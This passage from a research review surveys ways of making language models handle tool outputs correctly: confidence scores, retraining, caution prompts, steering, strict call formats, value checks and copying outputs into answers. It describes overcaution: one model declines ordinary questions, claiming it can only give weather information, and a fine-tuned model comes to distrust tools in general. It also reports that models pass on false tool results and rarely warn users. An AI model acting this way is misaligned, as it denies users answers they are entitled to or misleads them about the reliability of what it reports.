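Suppose a program for the loan has 20 tokens. The model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the number of years only 0.40. The score, a geometric mean, is (0.99¹⁹ × 0.40)^(1/20) ≈ 0.946, so the model is told to reconsider. An ordinary average would be 0.9605, just above the threshold, because it gives less weight to one low value. But if the program had 100 tokens, with the other 99 still at 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.981 and the model would be told to trust the output, so one uncertain argument can go undetected in a long program.

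Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight models and five sets of mathematics problems. The last two columns give the gains on two of those sets. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Average without the method | Average with it | Gain | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 | 60.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 | 61.2 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
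| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 | 58.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 16.6 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 | 55.2 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Every model improved, but the averages give equal weight to sets of very different sizes. About 70% of ReTool-32B's gain comes from two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it solved roughly four more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. It gained 2.8 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

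The six larger models gained 1.1 to 3.0 points on MATH-500, about what you would expect from ending overrides, which affected an estimated 2% to 3% of their runs. On Minerva, the four 7-billion-parameter models gained 10 to 17 points, more than the estimated override rate of about 10% for that set. Either overrides were more common there than estimated, or the method also helped in other ways, perhaps by making models rewrite weak programs.

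The method also reduced the amount of text by 5% to 11% and the running time by 6% to 14% in the four models for which the researchers published these figures. A developer needs access to the token probabilities to use it.

### Does confidence identify the right calls?

The method reduced the share of errors in which a model had ignored a correct result, although some models still ignored results they had been told to trust. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the models also accepted more wrong outputs, and a rise in average accuracy could hide this. Suppose 100 high-scoring programs contradict the model's reasoning. The code alone is right in 70 cases, the reasoning alone in 15 and neither in 15. Without the method, the model follows its reasoning 40% of the time in each group. If it now always follows the code, it gains 28 right answers and loses 6, but it also accepts 12 more wrong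 outputs.

The best evidence that the score helps separate outputs that deserve trust from those that don't comes from changing the threshold. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the models were always told to trust the output, or so high that they were always told to reconsider. Accuracy changed little for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. The researchers seem to have chosen 0.96 using the same five problem sets, but three models also gained 4.4 to 6.7 points on AIME 2025, or about one or two problems out of 30.

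Xu and colleagues also found that the score rises with the quality of the reasoning before the code, as rated by another model. That is indirect evidence, since sound-looking reasoning can still lead to a wrong program. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It found an average gap of about 0.80 between token-based confidence and success at writing secure code, which could mean, for example, that a model is 95% confident but right 15% of the time.

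The method can work even when a model is overconfident, because it only needs wrong programs to score lower than right ones. But *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that scores combining all the token probabilities often indicated high confidence in wrong answers on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Measures based on the least certain token tended to be better calibrated. This fits the loan example, where the one doubtful value had little effect on the score because the program was long.

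No version of the score can detect an error the model makes with full confidence. If the model writes the simple-interest formula for the loan with probability 0.99 for every token, the score is 0.99. The software then instructs the model to trust $1,500, even if later reasoning would have led it to the right formula. The method therefore makes the model less likely to recover from silent errors like this one.

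### Retraining a model to judge its tools

Varlamov and colleagues retrained the four small models from their test of correct and false outputs. Each question supplied one training example with a correct tool output, which the model should follow, and one with a false output, where it should give the verified answer instead. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trained it to avoid a rejected one. The researchers trained each model on half the questions, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

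They counted a method as successful if the model kept more of its correct answers when the tool's output was false, with no detectable drop in how often it followed correct outputs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Kept its correct answer against a false output | Followed a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | +14.3 | No detected change |
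| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | +5.8 | No detected loss |
| gemma-2-9b-it | Fine-tuning | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | DPO | +9.3 | No detected loss |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | No gain | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | No detected change | No detected change |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Fine-tuning | +41.8 | −27.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Both methods succeeded on Llama and gemma and failed on Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning made Mistral distrust tools in general, though it would have looked like the study's biggest success if the researchers had measured only its resistance to false outputs. The rate at which it declined to answer when the tool reported that its service was unavailable also fell by 57.7 points.

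Fine-tuned Gemma comes closest to passing the test for a remedy, since it followed correct tool outputs more often and false ones less often. But when its own answer was also wrong, it repeated the false output in 83.6% of cases, up from 79.4% before training. After training, Qwen accepted both correct and false outputs more often.

Earlier in the same project, DPO appeared to raise Llama's retention of correct answers by 24 points, but related questions could appear in both the training and test data. After the researchers removed this overlap and retrained the model, the gain fell to 5.8 points.

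Yang and colleagues had less success with larger models and web search. DPO reduced the adoption of false results in all three models they trained. The largest reduction was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, whether the results were correct or false, largely preserved accuracy, but two of the three models then adopted more false results.

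These studies used factual questions, so retraining may work differently for mathematics models. Xu and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Prompts that ask for caution

Prompts are much easier to change than models. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The first was to compare tool results with the model's own knowledge, the second to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to tell the user about any conflict. The table gives the average percentages.

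| Added instruction | Code: right with correct output | Code: adopted false output | Search: right with correct output | Search: adopted false output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 40.2 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Compare | 100.0 | 31.2 | 90.9 | 67.6 |
| Verify | 99.9 | 30.4 | 94.2 | 70.0 |
| Disclose | 99.9 | 38.6 | 93.3 | 72.0 |

With the instruction to verify, models adopted false results less often, and their accuracy didn't fall. The instruction to compare reduced adoption further in web search, but models also gave more wrong answers when the search results were correct. In the code tests, models almost never overrode a correct output to begin with, so the experiment couldn't show whether any instruction prevents overrides.

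Similar instructions did more harm to the small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested. When warned that tool outputs may be wrong or out of date, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 13 percentage points more of its correct answers, but it followed correct outputs 7 points less often. With a stronger prompt that told it to trust its own knowledge when confident, it kept 32 points more of its correct answers and followed correct outputs 9 points less often. A third prompt, which let the model point out a conflict and decline to answer, reduced the share of correct outputs it followed from 88% to 24%.

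The most promising sentence in that study, which was not a warning, told the model that it couldn't call the tool again. It made Llama more likely to follow correct outputs, and the researchers detected no change in how often Llama kept a correct answer when the tool's output was false. This roughly meets the test for a remedy, though the interval for the second effect allows a change of several points in either direction. The finding was also accidental and comes from one small model, and the sentence would be no use in a system where the model should call the tool again.

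Cheng and colleagues tested vigilance prompts, which warn a model about possible misinformation. These reduced the share of questions on which the model's memory and tool answers differed, but only from 14.1% to 13.8% for GPT-4o and from 26.9% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Adding retrieved documents reduced it more, to 11.5% and 17.9%. But a lower rate of disagreement isn't necessarily an improvement, because both answers might be the same wrong value. It's also unclear what the models were told, because the paper describes the prompt as a warning about misinformation in one place and gives an example that tells the model to defer to the tool in another.

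### Reliability labels and steering

A tool could also attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results and told the models to consider them. The models adopted 75.4% of the false results without labels, 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". Even a high numerical score, 0.95 out of 1, reduced adoption to 73.7%, so part of the effect may come from the instruction to think about reliability. The researchers tested labels only on false results, so they did not measure whether a "Low" label also makes models reject correct ones.

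Labels from a working tool also can't show whether the model gave it the right inputs. A calculator could correctly label every output as reliable, including the interest on a loan at 500%, because it has no information about what the user asked.

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its prompt. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after a false code output and after a correct one, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it wrote. At a mild setting, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and became more accurate when outputs were false, without losing accuracy when they were correct. The other two models adopted fewer false results but had no similar gain in accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three models became less accurate even when outputs were correct.

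Varlamov and colleagues found a related problem in small trials on an earlier version of their benchmark. Steering could stop a model from repeating the tool's value, but the model usually gave some third answer instead of returning to its own correct one. So a lower rate of adoption is, on its own, weak evidence that steering has improved a model's judgement.

### Strict formats for calls

Software can also take some decisions away from the model. In constrained decoding, the technique behind strict formats, it blocks every token that would break the declared format of a call. This is very effective against malformed calls. In a test by Varlamov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called tools properly in 32.8% of cases when it was free to choose how to call them. Retraining raised this only to 36.0%, while a strict format raised it to 99.2%. The format did not affect what the model then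 did with the tool's output.

Constrained decoding forces a model to write tool calls in a valid format, but the calls can still contain the wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both format and correctness on the BFCL benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of calls in a valid format by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models already wrote every call in a valid format, and constrained decoding didn't increase their share of correct calls. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of valid calls that BFCL still rejected. In one, a model called a tax calculator without the city because that field was optional.

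Strict formats may make obvious errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models on tasks that mostly required an answer in a fixed format rather than a tool call. These are the results per 100 outputs, with the last row calculated from the other two.

| Output | Format requested in the prompt | Format enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 38.5 | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong content | 49.5 | 88.9 |
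| Valid format, right content | 12.0 | 11.1 |

The enforced format did not increase the number of usable right answers. Nearly all the outputs that would have failed with an error were instead valid but had the wrong content, and an application would pass them on without reporting an error. A developer who judged the change by the number of error messages would therefore think it had solved the problem. These models were very weak at the tasks, so the harm would probably be much smaller with a strong model.

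Another strict format limits the model to a fixed list of tool names. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), enforcing valid names raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. However, *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that such a list can remove the option of calling no tool. A model with only a weather tool might then have to use it for a legal question, so the list needs a "no tool" entry.

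Lee and colleagues also tried changing tool names instead of restricting the model. They had each model suggest 32 names for a tool based on its description, then used the name that most resembled the other suggestions. These familiar names mostly prevented errors that the software would have caught anyway. Llama-3.1-8B invented 80% fewer tools. On a second benchmark, it chose the right tool in 68.6% of 105 cases, up from 58.1%, but the share with the right parameters rose by only one case, from 17.1% to 18.1%.

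### Checking the values themselves

Range and unit checks can catch errors that a format misses because they examine the value. A limit on the loan program's annual rate would catch the 5 entered for 5%, but not a term of two years entered instead of three.

Such checks would catch only some of the kidney calculator errors. A 150 kg limit on weight would reject the patient's 159 pounds entered as kilograms, but it would also reject a patient who really weighs 160 kg. Requiring the model to state the unit would be safer, because the software could then convert 159 pounds to 72 kg. The wrong age, the old creatinine level and the invented weight would still pass.

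Checks like these work best against large mistakes, such as mixed-up units or a misplaced decimal point. For smaller mistakes, software could supply the argument directly, for example by copying the patient's age from the medical record or converting "last week" into dates by a fixed rule. Converting dates this way might prevent many of the time errors in PluginEval. There is little published evidence on how many wrong calls these measures prevent.

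### Copying the output and showing it to the user

If software copies the tool's output into the final answer, the model can't override it. For example, the model could write "The total interest is {total}", and the software would fill in $1,576.25. With the invented success rates used earlier for a single call (95% for the argument, 97% for reading and 96% for keeping the value), perfect copying would raise accuracy from 88.5% to 95%. If software also passed values between calls, the chance of getting all five calls right in a five-call task would rise from 54% to 77%.

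This assumes that the output is a single value. With the full loan table, the model still has to choose a field and could write {year_3_interest} by mistake, so copying would prevent overrides but not every misreading. Copying also removes the model's chance to reject the result of a wrong call. If the model could recover from half of its wrong calls without copying, its accuracy would be 91%, and copying would add 4 points instead of 6.5.

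Copying therefore fails the second half of the test, because every false result reaches the user. It is still a good choice when the model's calls are more reliable than its own answers, as with long multiplication or looking up a bank balance. But it works badly for hard mathematics problems, where a program often calculates only an intermediate step. That may be one reason the mathematics models lost accuracy when Xu and colleagues always told them to trust the output.

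A less drastic measure is to show the user the tool's output next to the model's answer. This would make many overrides and misreadings visible, though it wouldn't change the answer. A user who saw an answer of $1,500 above a table totaling $1,576.25 would have an obvious reason to question it. To reveal a wrong argument, the application would also have to show the call in readable form, such as "annual rate: 500%".

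Models rarely provide this information themselves. Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of answers that adopted false results from search or code included a warning to the user. People seem to want such warnings. Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 conflicts between a model and its tool, and the annotators generally preferred an answer that mentioned the disagreement. But ordinary users might not read a raw output, especially a long one.

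### Offering a tool only when the question needs it

A developer can also avoid these errors by not offering the model a tool for questions that don't need one. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that an unnecessary tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. They wrote 500 questions, across ten subjects, that models could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked six models each question first with no tool, then with a tool that was related to the subject but couldn't provide the answer, such as one that looks up astronomical data.

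The share of right answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. The table shows large differences between the models. The last column gives the share of right answers when the prompt also explained that the tool was optional and didn't limit what the model could answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Called the tool | Right with the tool and explanation |
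|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Llama often called the tool unnecessarily, but when Flash-Lite failed, it usually hadn't called the tool at all. Flash-Lite could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but once it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool as a limit on what it could answer. Flash-Lite would have scored high on a benchmark that rewards models for not calling irrelevant tools.

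The explanation raised the average with the tool to 88%, but it discouraged some necessary calls. On questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%, and answered 79.8% correctly, down from 84.6%. Removing the tool would avoid the problem entirely on questions like these, but another program or model would have to decide which questions need it. If it withheld the calculator from the loan question, the user would get the closed-book answer.

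The size of the drop probably doesn't generalize to most applications. Paturi and colleagues chose questions that the tool couldn't help with, offered only one tool at a time and asked each question once per condition. Two of the six models were hardly affected. A developer can check whether a model has this problem by running the same questions with and without the tool.
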